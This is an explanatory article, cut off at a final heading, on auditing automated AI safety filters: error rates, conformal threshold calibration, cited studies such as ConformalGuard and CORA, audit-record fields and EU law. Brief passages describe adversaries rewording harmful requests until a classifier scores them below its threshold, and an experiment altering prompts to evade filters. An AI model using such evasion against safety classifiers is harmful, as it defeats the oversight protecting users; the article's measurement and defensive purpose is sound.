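# Audit logs of automated AI safety decisions, and checking their realised error rates against the calibrated targets

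## Automated safety decisions, their two kinds of error, and the audit log

A safety filter is a model or a set of rules that scores an item for harm and then allows it, blocks it or escalates it for a closer look, without a human deciding first. The item may be a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a post on a social network. Companies use safety filters mainly because of the volume of items. Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that the company removes millions of posts and accounts from Facebook and Instagram every day, most of them automatically.

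Such a filter makes two kinds of mistake. It lets some harmful items through and blocks some harmless ones. Before launch, an operator can tune the filter on examples that people have already judged, so that each kind of mistake stays below a stated rate. An audit log records each decision the filter then makes on real traffic, so somebody can check later whether the mistakes stayed below those rates.

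### From a score to an action

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes classifiers (smaller AI models that sort text into categories) that run on every user request to the company's Claude Fable 5 model. They also check whatever else the model reads, such as files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. When a classifier flags, say, a request to build malware, the system usually hands the request to a less capable Claude model and shows the user a notice. If the user has turned this fallback off, the conversation pauses instead. Both count as blocks here because Fable 5 does not answer.

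On a social network, much of the filtering happens after publication. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the process. Automated systems compare each upload with databases of known violating material and block any match. Everything else goes live, typically within seconds. A classifier or a user may later flag the post, and human moderators review it unless the system removes it automatically. The author can appeal.

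Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two automated steps. A model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, whether X acts automatically or sends a post to human review depends on the model's past accuracy. An error in measuring that accuracy therefore changes how many posts the system acts on without human review.

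OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's moderation model, uses a frame from a war film as an example. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to 0 for the other categories, and the model flags it for violence only. The flag does not itself block the image. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and a developer turns a score into an action by choosing a threshold, the score at or above which the filter blocks. The application would block this frame at a threshold of 0.8 and show it at 0.9. The block is a mistake if the application's rules allow pictures of film violence, which cannot be determined from the score.

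### The two errors and the rates that count them

Once someone has established whether an item was harmful, the decision about it falls into one of four categories. By convention, a block is the "positive" result.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful item** | true positive (TP): a catch | false negative (FN): a miss |
| **Harmless item** | false positive (FP): a wrongful block | true negative (TN): a correct pass |

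If the letters also stand for the number of items in each cell, the usual rates are these:

- False-negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful items that the filter allows.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that it blocks, which is 1 minus the FNR.
- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it blocks.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of blocks that were right.
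- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all items that are harmful.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs around its customer-facing AI agents. It calls the FNR the "false-approved rate" and the FPR the "false-blocked rate", but the formulas are the same. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, says that a high FPR makes the product worse to use and a high FNR exposes users to unsafe content.

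The FNR and the FPR each use one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the share of harmful requests in the traffic even if both error rates stay the same. Of the 2,076 main test messages in the Uber benchmark, 892 should be blocked, a prevalence of 43 percent. The best configuration that Pal and colleagues tested had an FNR of 4.7 percent and an FPR of 3.6 percent, giving a precision of about 95 percent. If one request in 200 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 12 percent. Nearly nine in ten blocked requests would then be harmless, even though the filter would be no worse than before.

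All of these rates depend on where the operator draws the line between harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that its classifier still keeps a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic counts blocks of very low-risk requests inside that margin as false positives. Another operator could write a policy that prohibits every request in the margin, count the same blocks as correct, and publish a lower FPR without changing any decisions.

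### An invented filter with fixed numbers

In this invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a month, 5,000 of which are harmful (a prevalence of 0.5 percent). A filter allows or blocks each request and escalates none. Its operator has set targets of 5 percent for the false negative rate (FNR) and 1 percent for the false positive rate (FPR).

These figures are plausible, though. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) also uses a one percent FPR as its example of a strict limit, and finds that a filter that reasons in words before its verdict kept only about a tenth of its recall under that limit. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent, measured by views of content rather than number of posts.

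If the invented filter meets both targets exactly, its month looks like this.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmful** | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| **Harmless** | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| **Total** | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,750 / 14,700, or about 32 percent. About two in three blocks therefore hit harmless requests, even though the filter performed exactly as its operator promised that month. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so blocking 1 percent of the harmless requests produces more blocks than catching 95 percent of the harmful ones. Of the 985,300 allowed requests, 250 are harmful, or about one in 3,900.

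The choice of denominator matters just as much with real figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that less than one in every thousand pieces of content produced was removed by mistake. Both figures count the same wrongful removals, and neither covers harmful posts that stayed up.

### Why the filter's own output does not reveal its error rates

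The operator of the invented filter knows the bottom row of the table, 14,700 blocks and 985,300 passes, because the system produced those decisions. Filling in the rows above it requires knowing which requests were harmful. Filters with very different error rates can produce the same bottom row. For example, a filter that catches only 3,750 of the 5,000 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10,950 harmless ones also blocks 14,700 requests, so a dashboard would show the same block rate of 1.47 percent. Its FPR is 1.1 percent, close to target, but its FNR is 25 percent, five times the target.

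A filter's block rate can put an upper limit on its FPR, but not on its FNR. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's newer jailbreak filter on a month of production traffic, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Even if every flag was wrong, the filter wrongly flagged only about one query in 2,000, so its FPR was at most about 0.05 percent, provided that nearly all traffic is harmless, which seems safe to assume. The FNR could still be high, because a filter can have a low block rate by missing most harmful queries.

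The same caution applies to a change in the number of blocks. Anthropic reports that its August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85 percent in its own testing. Most of the removed fallbacks were probably false positives, given how broad the first classifier was, and Anthropic checked that the new one still generally fires on harmful requests. But the 85 percent figure covers both correct and incorrect blocks, so nobody can convert it into an FPR without labels.

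Reviewing every block would give the operator the exact precision and a close estimate of the FPR, but not the FNR. Suppose that careful reviewers read all 14,700 blocks in the invented example and correctly sort them into 4,750 catches and 9,950 wrongful blocks. The wrongful blocks are about 1.0 percent of the harmless traffic, whether the allowed requests include 250 misses or 5,000. But the FNR is zero if there are no misses, 5 percent if there are 250, and 50 percent if there are 4,750. The operator can narrow that range only by reviewing allowed requests, and if 250 of them are misses, a reviewer who samples at random reads about 3,900 requests, on average, for each miss found.

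Complaints have the same bias. Users with legitimate questions notice when they are blocked, and Anthropic asks them to report it, but users who wanted something harmful and got it have no reason to complain. Missed posts on a social network are somewhat easier to find because other people see them and can report them, while usually nobody else sees a private conversation with a chatbot.

The operator also cannot reuse the error rates from before launch, because an error rate depends on both the filter and its traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the earlier version of Anthropic's jailbreak filter, reports an FPR of 1.50 percent on the chemistry questions of one standard test, MMLU, and 26.05 percent on those of a harder one, GPQA. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studies text-similarity filters for AI agents. Its threshold produced no alerts on 192 harmless calibration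 items for either of two models. On new harmless items, with different request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8 percent) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9 percent). The samples are small and the study changed the material deliberately, so these figures do not predict error rates in a typical deployment. They do show that a threshold can produce no false alarms on the examples used for tuning and still produce many on new ones.

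An audit should therefore compare the target rate, which the operator chose the threshold to meet, with the realised rate, which is the filter's error rate on traffic after deployment. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) divides the realised FPR by its target, so a ratio of 1 means the filter is on target. For the invented filter, a ratio of 2 would mean 19,900 wrongful blocks a month when the operator had accepted 9,950.

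### Operational logs and audit records

Most services already keep operational logs to help engineers keep the system running. These logs record request counts, response times, failures and perhaps the share of requests blocked each hour. NIST (1997), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats performance logs as a complement to audit trails, because a sudden rise in disk use, for example, could point to a security problem. A jump in the hourly block rate can similarly hint at a safety problem, but it does not show which decision was wrong.

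An audit record has to support that judgement. NIST's glossary of security terms defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from inception to result. One of its definitions of *audit log* is "A record providing documentary evidence of specific events."

An audit record for a safety filter is the stored entry for one decision, with enough context for someone to reconstruct and judge it later. For the war-film frame, an operational log might add one to the count of blocks. The audit record would let someone unfamiliar with the case find, months later, the frame itself, the score of 0.86, the threshold of 0.8, the action and the model version. The version matters because a score of 0.86 is hard to interpret without it. OpenAI suggests using the category scores in audit trails, but also warns that it keeps upgrading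 the model behind them, so policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

Even a perfect record of this sort doesn't show whether the item was harmful, which is needed to place the decision in the table. A reference label may supply this later, but it is a judgement by a person or another model and can be wrong. Without labels, audit records, however many there are, can fill in only the table's bottom row.

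The operator of the hypothetical filter has to decide before the month begins what to record about each request, because nobody can label a request that the system did not keep. The operator then has to choose which records to label and how to tell a breach of the 5 percent target from chance variation in the sample. If the estimates match the targets of 5 percent and 1 percent, the operator still has to determine what this shows about the filter and whether it gives any reason to expect the same rates next month.

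## What a calibrated threshold promises

Before launch, the operator of the invented filter collects 199 requests that people have judged harmful and scores each one with the filter's model. It then has to pick a threshold from these scores. A low threshold misses few harmful requests but blocks many harmless ones, so the operator wants the highest threshold that still meets the 5 percent FNR target.

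"Meets the target" can mean three things. The first is that the filter missed at most 5 percent of the 199 examples, which is only an observed rate. The second, an average guarantee, is that the operator's method for choosing thresholds gives an FNR of at most 5 percent on average over all the sets of examples the operator might have drawn. The third, a confidence guarantee, is that the one threshold the operator chose has an FNR of at most 5 percent, with a stated confidence such as 95 percent.

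Both guarantees concern the true FNR, the share of harmful requests the filter would miss in an unlimited supply of the same kind as the examples. An auditor comparing a realised rate with "the 5 percent target" needs to know which guarantee the operator made, because a true FNR of 7 percent is unremarkable under one and should be very rare under the other.

### Counting misses on the examples

The operator sorts the 199 scores from lowest to highest. If it places the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, nine examples fall below it and get through. Nine misses in 199 is 4.5 percent, and ten would be just over 5 percent, so this is the highest threshold with an acceptable observed miss rate.

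The count alone is weak evidence about new requests. The operator raised the threshold until the examples only just passed, so the observed rate tends to be lower than the true one. The gap is large in small sets. With 20 examples, this rule allows one miss, or exactly 5 percent, but the true FNR averages 9.5 percent (derived below). *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) tests the same rule in a simulation and finds that it does not give a high probability that the true error rate stays under its limit.

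The observed rate is even less reliable if the operator has already used the same examples for another purpose, such as choosing between two models or rewording a prompt. The operator will then have picked the model or prompt partly because it happened to suit those examples.

### The average guarantee

A small correction turns the count into a guarantee. Let k be the number of misses among n harmful examples, and α the target. The operator may use the highest threshold for which

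(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next harmful request as a miss in advance. With 199 examples and a 5 percent target, the corrected rule allows nine misses, because (9 + 1) / 200 = 5 percent. The observed-rate rule also allows nine. With 200 examples, the observed-rate rule allows ten misses, because 10 / 200 = 5 percent, but the corrected rule still allows only nine.

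The rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. It assumes that the calibration examples and the next harmful request are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption.

The proof uses only ranks. Suppose that no two scores are equal, and that the next harmful request is ranked with the 199 examples from lowest score to highest. Under exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. The filter misses the request if its score is below the threshold, which is the tenth-lowest score among the examples. That happens when at most nine examples score lower than the request, which gives it a rank from 1 to 10. The chance of this is 10 in 200, or 5 percent. Ties can only reduce that chance, because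 the filter blocks anything that scores exactly at the threshold.

The same argument explains the figure for 20 examples. One permitted miss puts the threshold at the second-lowest score, so the filter misses a new request if it ranks 1 or 2 out of 21, which has a 9.5 percent chance of happening. The argument also sets a minimum sample of 19 examples. With fewer, the chance of missing a new request is at least 1 / (n + 1), which exceeds 5 percent even if the filter misses none of the examples, so the operator can keep the guarantee only by blocking everything.

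The proof does not require the scores to be accurate. The guarantee would hold even if a model scored requests at random, but the filter would then block about 95 percent of all traffic, including harmless requests. The guarantee also does not depend on how common harmful requests are, because the operator calibrates only on harmful examples. It would still hold if the number of harmful requests doubled next month, provided their mix stayed the same. A guarantee for the FPR works in the same way but needs its own set of harmless examples, at least 99 of them for a 1 percent target.

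Many errors are matters of degree, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that an image model overlooks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rule to such cases. They give each item a loss between 0 and some maximum B, and they describe the filter's strictness by a setting λ, where a larger λ means a stricter filter and never a larger loss. If R(λ) is the average loss on the n examples, the rule picks the least strict λ for which

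n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, this reduces to (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. The proof compares the chosen setting with the fully informed setting, which the operator would have picked if it had also known the next item's loss. The rule assigns that item the worst possible loss, B, so the chosen setting is at least as strict as the fully informed one, and the next item's loss is no higher under it. The fully informed setting depends on the n + 1 items but not on their order. By exchangeability, each item is equally likely to have been last, so the last item's expected loss under that setting equals the average loss over all n + 1 items, which is at most α.

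This argument fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss. With one threshold on one score, that cannot happen to the FNR, because lowering the threshold never creates a miss. It cannot happen to the FPR either, provided "stricter" means a higher threshold, because raising the threshold never creates a wrongful block. Precision can fall as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold also removes correct blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when stricter settings can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their fix replaces each item's loss with the worst value it takes at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average loss, which avoids inflating each item's loss but has a guarantee only in the limit of many examples.

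### How far one calibration can land from its target

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the average in the guarantee is over both the calibration data and the new request. An operator, however, calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. If its 199 examples happened to include few of the harmful requests that the model scores low, the threshold will be too high all month.

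For independent examples and continuous scores, the size of this effect has an exact formula. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces it to Vovk. The derivation replaces each example's score with the share of the harmful population that scores below it. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the model. The threshold's true FNR is the tenth-smallest of the 199 shares, so it follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution. In general, a threshold that allows k misses among n examples has a true FNR that follows Beta(k + 1, n − k).

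Beta(10, 190) has a mean of 5 percent, as the guarantee requires, and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The true FNR is above 5 percent in about 46 percent of calibrations. In the middle 90 percent of calibrations, it is between about 2.8 and 7.8 percent. For the invented filter, which receives 5,000 harmful requests a month, that range corresponds to about 140 to 390 expected misses a month, even if every operator follows the same sound procedure and reports it truthfully.

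Real data show the same scatter. Angelopoulos and colleagues took a model that marks polyps in images of the gut and used 1,000 images to calibrate it to miss at most 10 percent of polyp pixels. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87 percent with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have exceeded 10 percent in a large minority of the splits. Part of that spread comes from testing on only 781 images.

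More examples narrow the range slowly. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are sufficient for most purposes. With 999 harmful examples, the rule would allow 49 misses, and the standard deviation of the true FNR would fall from 1.5 points to 0.7. The chance of exceeding 5 percent would still be close to one half, because the rule sets the average FNR exactly at the target.

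### The confidence guarantee

An operator that wants to guard against an unlucky calibration has to aim for an error rate below the target. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) defines a guarantee that the true error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over the draw of the calibration examples. For the invented filter, α is 5 percent, and δ is also 5 percent if the operator wants 95 percent confidence.

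Their method computes, for each candidate threshold, an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, and accepts the least strict threshold at which the bound stays below α there and at every stricter threshold. For errors that either happen or do not, they recommend the exact binomial bound. In that case the method amounts to a simple question. If the true FNR were exactly 5 percent, how likely would it be to see this few misses? The operator needs that probability to be at most 5 percent:

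P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ

With 199 examples, four or fewer misses would occur 2.7 percent of the time and five or fewer 6.4 percent of the time. The operator can therefore allow up to four misses. The upper bound on the FNR is about 4.5 percent after four misses and about 5.2 percent after five.

| Promise | Rule | Misses allowed among 199 | Average true FNR | Chance that the true FNR exceeds 5% |
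|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Observed rate | k / n ≤ 5% | 9 | 5.0% | 46% |
| Average guarantee | (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 5% | 9 | 5.0% | 46% |
| 95% confidence guarantee | P(Binomial(n, 5%) ≤ k) ≤ 5% | 4 | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The first two rows agree only because there are 199 examples. With 200, the observed-rate rule would allow ten misses, the true FNR would average 5.5 percent, and the chance of the true FNR exceeding the target would be 58 percent.

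Confidence requires a lower threshold, at the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth, which leads to more wrongful blocks. The increase depends on how many harmless requests score between the two, which the operator cannot learn from the harmful examples. With a larger calibration set, the threshold does not have to drop as far. With 999 examples the operator could allow 38 misses, and the average true FNR would rise from 2.5 to 3.9 percent, much closer to the limit. The minimum sample is also larger than for the average guarantee. A 5 percent target needs at least 59 harmful examples and a 1 percent target needs at least 299 harmless ones, with no errors allowed at either minimum.

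Statisticians studying classification with a hard limit on one kind of error reached the same rule independently. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes an algorithm that sets the threshold at one of the sorted calibration scores. The probability that the error rate exceeds the limit has an upper bound that depends only on the rank of that score, the limit and the number of calibration examples.

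*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) reaches the confidence guarantee by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds α. A small p-value (the probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis were true) counts against the hypothesis. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the operator has to correct for this. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each needs a p-value of at most 0.5 percent, which allows at most two misses among 199 examples. Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this tightening. The operator starts with the strictest candidate, tests each in turn at the full 5 percent and stops at the first failure, which brings the limit back to four misses. The operator must set the order before looking at the calibration data.

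This approach also works for rates such as precision that do not steadily rise or fall as the threshold rises, and it can hold several rates to their targets at once. The hypothetical operator could test every threshold against both the 5 percent FNR and the 1 percent FPR. If no threshold passes both tests, the method returns none, which is the right result when the model cannot separate harmful from harmless requests well enough.

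### ConformalGuard: three email filters and a 1 percent target

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of rule matters for language models that score emails. They assembled 39,935 public emails, a mix of legitimate, phishing and spam messages, and set a target false positive rate of 1 percent.

Three models gave each email a suspicion score between 0 and 1. BERT, a small language model, was trained further on 26,202 of the emails. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were only prompted for a probability of phishing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer generations, so the error rates don't show how well current models would do.

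Bista and colleagues set the ordinary method's threshold on a validation set that contained 1,705 legitimate emails. The conformal method used a separate calibration set of 2,000 legitimate emails. To compute a new email's p-value, they counted the calibration emails that scored at least as high, added 1, and divided the total by 2,001. The filter flags an email if its p-value is at most 1 percent, which means at most 19 of the 2,000 calibration emails scored at least as high. This is the same rule with the extra 1, applied to wrongful flags instead of misses. They then tested both methods on 7,991 emails, 3,911 of them legitimate.

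| Model | Distinct scores | FPR, validation threshold | FPR, conformal threshold | Recall, validation threshold | Recall, conformal threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept all three models under the target. It cut Claude's wrongful flags from about 156 to about 31, but the share of phishing and spam that got through rose from 6.2 to 12.5 percent. GPT-4o lost so much recall that Bista and colleagues would reject it for this job.

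Chance variation in a small validation set cannot explain the 4.0 percent figure, because a threshold with a true FPR of 4 percent would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and the target allows 17. Bista and colleagues attribute the figure to coarse scores, probably because these produce ties. Claude used only 11 different scores, so large groups of emails shared the same one. If software finds the score that marks off the top 1 percent of legitimate emails and flags everything at or above it, it flags the whole group with that score. Counting the flagged validation emails would have exposed the problem before launch. The comparison is therefore partly between a careless rule and a careful one, and a threshold set by careful counting on the validation set would probably have come close to the conformal result, as it did for BERT.

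Coarse scores also explain GPT-4o's poor recall. Its scores took ten values, and the two adjacent thresholds near the target had FPRs of 0.1 percent and 1.5 percent. A limit of 1 percent rules out the second, leaving the first and its poor recall. Claude's conformal threshold did not move when Bista and colleagues raised the target from 1 to 5 percent. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of converting scores to probabilities, gave both models exactly the same error rates as the validation threshold, because neither method can separate emails with equal scores.

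Two remedies raised GPT-4o's recall. In a second experiment, Bista and colleagues let the model's answers vary at random and averaged three scores per email. This increased the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the recall under the conformal threshold from 28.5 to 73.2 percent, while the FPR stayed at about 0.5 percent. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80 percent, with an average FPR of 1.1 percent. But about one decision in six then depended on the random draw, and nobody could reproduce those decisions without a record of it.

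The final test deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating and testing on emails from different sources. BERT, calibrated on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron, had an FPR of 2.1 percent on 801 legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection, twice the target. Not all of this is due to the change of source, since BERT already flagged 1.1 percent of the SpamAssassin emails in the matched comparison. GPT-4o's FPR on Enron mail rose from 0.1 to 1.7 percent after calibration on SpamAssassin, while Claude's stayed below 1 percent in both directions. In theory, if the distribution of legitimate mail shifts by ε, measured as total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event), the FPR is at most α + ε. With a 1 percent target, a shift of 2 percent raises this limit from 1 to 3 percent.

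### CORA: the same rule with another denominator

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the average guarantee to an AI agent that operates a phone. The agent proposes an action, such as tapping a payment button, and a model called the Guardian scores its risk. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent think again.

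The loss is 1 if the phone carries out a harmful action, and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues average this loss over all proposed actions, harmless ones included. In a test on 1,075 proposed actions, the threshold calibrated to a 5 percent limit let through about 90 percent of them, and 2.42 percent of all proposals were harmful actions that the phone carried out.

That figure is a share of all proposed actions, so it is not an FNR, whose denominator contains only harmful items. If one proposed action in ten were harmful, 2.42 percent of all actions would be an FNR of about 24 percent. The gap widens as harmful items become rarer. The invented filter could meet a 5 percent limit of CORA's kind without blocking anything, because only 0.5 percent of its requests are harmful.

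The guarantee also covers only the threshold that the operator calibrated. In another test of CORA at the same threshold, with the second model active, 5.67 percent of proposed actions were harmful and went ahead, above the 5 percent limit. The share of all proposed actions carried out also rose, to 93.3 percent, probably because the second model released some that the threshold had held back. An operator who uses a chain of filters therefore has to calibrate the chain's final decision.

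Exchangeability is harder to defend for agents than for separate emails, because the steps of one task resemble each other. Feng and colleagues therefore put all steps of a task in the same set when they split their data into training, calibration and test sets. The same problem arises for a chatbot filter if twenty of its 199 harmful examples come from one long conversation.

### Errors outside the guarantee

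Both guarantees limit a rate over all harmful requests together. Suppose one harmful request in twenty is in a language that the invented filter's model cannot read. The filter could miss all of those, catch all the others and still have an FNR of exactly 5 percent. An operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each language, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe for groups in general, but this requires at least 19 harmful examples in each language.

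The FNR also counts every miss equally, whether the user obtained a mild insult or instructions for a weapon. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) extend the average guarantee to measures that concentrate on the worst losses. They also point out that limiting the FNR can lead to a large FPR, which calibrating on harmful examples alone would not reveal.

The remaining gaps arise when exchangeability fails. A new product feature or a news event can bring in harmful requests unlike the 199 examples, and the guarantee does not cover those requests. Adversaries violate the assumption deliberately by rewording a harmful request until it scores below the threshold, and the 5 percent figure does not limit how often they succeed.

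## What an audit record should contain, and how records go missing

The operator of the hypothetical filter has fixed its threshold. Before the month's 1,000,000 requests arrive, the operator must decide what the system will store about each one.

### One record, field by field

The table shows a complete record for one of the 250 harmful requests that the filter lets through in the invented month. The system writes every entry at the moment of the decision except the last, which a reviewer adds later.

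| Field | Example entry | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ID and time | 373812; 12 March 2026, 14:07:22 UTC | Which request was this, and which month's rate does it belong to? |
| Content | Pointer to an encrypted copy of the full request, and a hash of it | What should a reviewer judge, and is it the text that the filter scored? |
| Versions | Model 4.1, prompt 12, policy 7 | Which filter decided, and under which rules? |
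| Raw score and its status | 0.41; valid | Did the model return a usable score, and how far was it from the threshold? |
| Threshold in force | 0.62 | Did the system follow its own rule? |
| Calibration ID | CAL-07: FNR of at most 5 percent, average guarantee, 199 harmful examples, 10 February 2026 | Which promise should the realised rate be compared with? |
| Recommended action | Allow | What did the filter decide? |
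| Actual action | Allow | What happened to the request? |
| Mode | Enforced | Could the filter's decision take effect? |
| Human override | None | Did a person change the outcome? |
| Strata | Portuguese; text only; consumer app | Does the error rate differ between groups? |
| Inclusion probability | 0.01 | How many similar requests does this one represent if the operator draws it for labelling? |
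| Reference label (added later) | Harmful; human reviewer; 9 April 2026; guideline version 3 | Was the decision right, who says so, and by which rules? |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. It can confirm that a stored request is the one the filter scored, but nobody can read the request from it.

If an audit record lacks the content, reviewers have nothing to label, and the operator can calculate neither error rate. A partial copy can be just as useless. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried to measure how well several newer language models recognise harmful prompts. The test script built both the harmful and harmless sets from stored copies that held only the first 60 characters of each prompt. The two sets no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so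 Leong reported no error rates for those models.

Each score needs a status beside it because software can store an error as a number. Leong's scores were meant to run from 0 to 1, but two of those stored for harmless prompts were 5.0 and 1945.0. Both were parsing errors, and the analysis clipped them to 1.0, which turned each into a false alarm. If a starting score is missing, a reader can't tell whether an attack pushed it below the threshold. In another of Leong's experiments, an attacker altered 20 prompts to push the scores of two filters below 0.5, and appeared to succeed with six. Leong had the starting scores for only four of the six, and in two of those four the targeted filter had already scored the prompt below 0.5.

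If the record omits the threshold, a monthly error rate can hide a threshold change. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold mid-month, and half of the month's 5,000 harmful requests arrive before the change. The filter misses 8 percent of the first half (200 requests) and 2 percent of the second (50 requests). The FNR for the month is 5 percent, although neither threshold had that rate. Without the calibration ID, an auditor can't tell whether the operator gave an average guarantee or a confidence guarantee, and so can't judge how serious a rate above 5 percent is.

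The recommended and actual actions can differ for several reasons. Operators often run a new filter in shadow mode first, where it scores real traffic and records what it would have done, but blocks nothing. After a month in shadow mode, the invented filter could have an FNR of 5 percent by its recommendations even though all 5,000 harmful requests reached the chatbot. A person may also release a blocked request, or a second model may overrule the first, as in the phone agent CORA. A target that the operator calibrated for the filter alone applies to the recommended action, although the actual action determines what users experienced.

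The remaining fields are used once labelling starts. The strata field lets the operator calculate a separate error rate for each language or product. The inclusion probability lets the operator estimate error rates for all traffic from the labelled records. The guideline version tells reviewers which rules applied when the filter made its decision. If the company bans a type of request in April and a reviewer applies the April rules to a March decision, a decision that was correct in March will be recorded as a miss.

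### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify situations where the system may present a risk, and support monitoring once it is in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) quotes these provisions and describes the required logs as tamper-resistant, but the quoted passages don't require tamper resistance or mention thresholds, target rates or the content of what the system judged.

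The duties do not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, a 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

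Most moderation filters will probably stay outside these rules even then. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Filtering posts or chatbot requests is not among them. In the European Commission's draft guidelines, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises them, a system cannot be high-risk under that annex if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses.

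A filter can still fall under the Act as part of a larger system or product. The draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. On that reading, a filter that discards abusive job applications before a second model ranks the rest would probably share the hiring system's high-risk status. The route for regulated products covers toys and treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health, so a filter that stops a talking toy from giving a child dangerous advice might also qualify. Both cases are uncertain because the guidelines are still a draft.

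The EU's Digital Services Act already applies, and it affects social networks more directly. When a hosting service removes or demotes a user's post for being illegal or breaking the service's terms, Article 17 requires the service to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means, and the ways to appeal. An auditor could take several fields of the table from the statement, including the actual action and the rule applied. But services don't send statements about posts that stay up, so even a complete archive of statements covers only the "filter blocks" column of the error table. Calculating the FNR also requires the other column.

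### Standards and existing log formats

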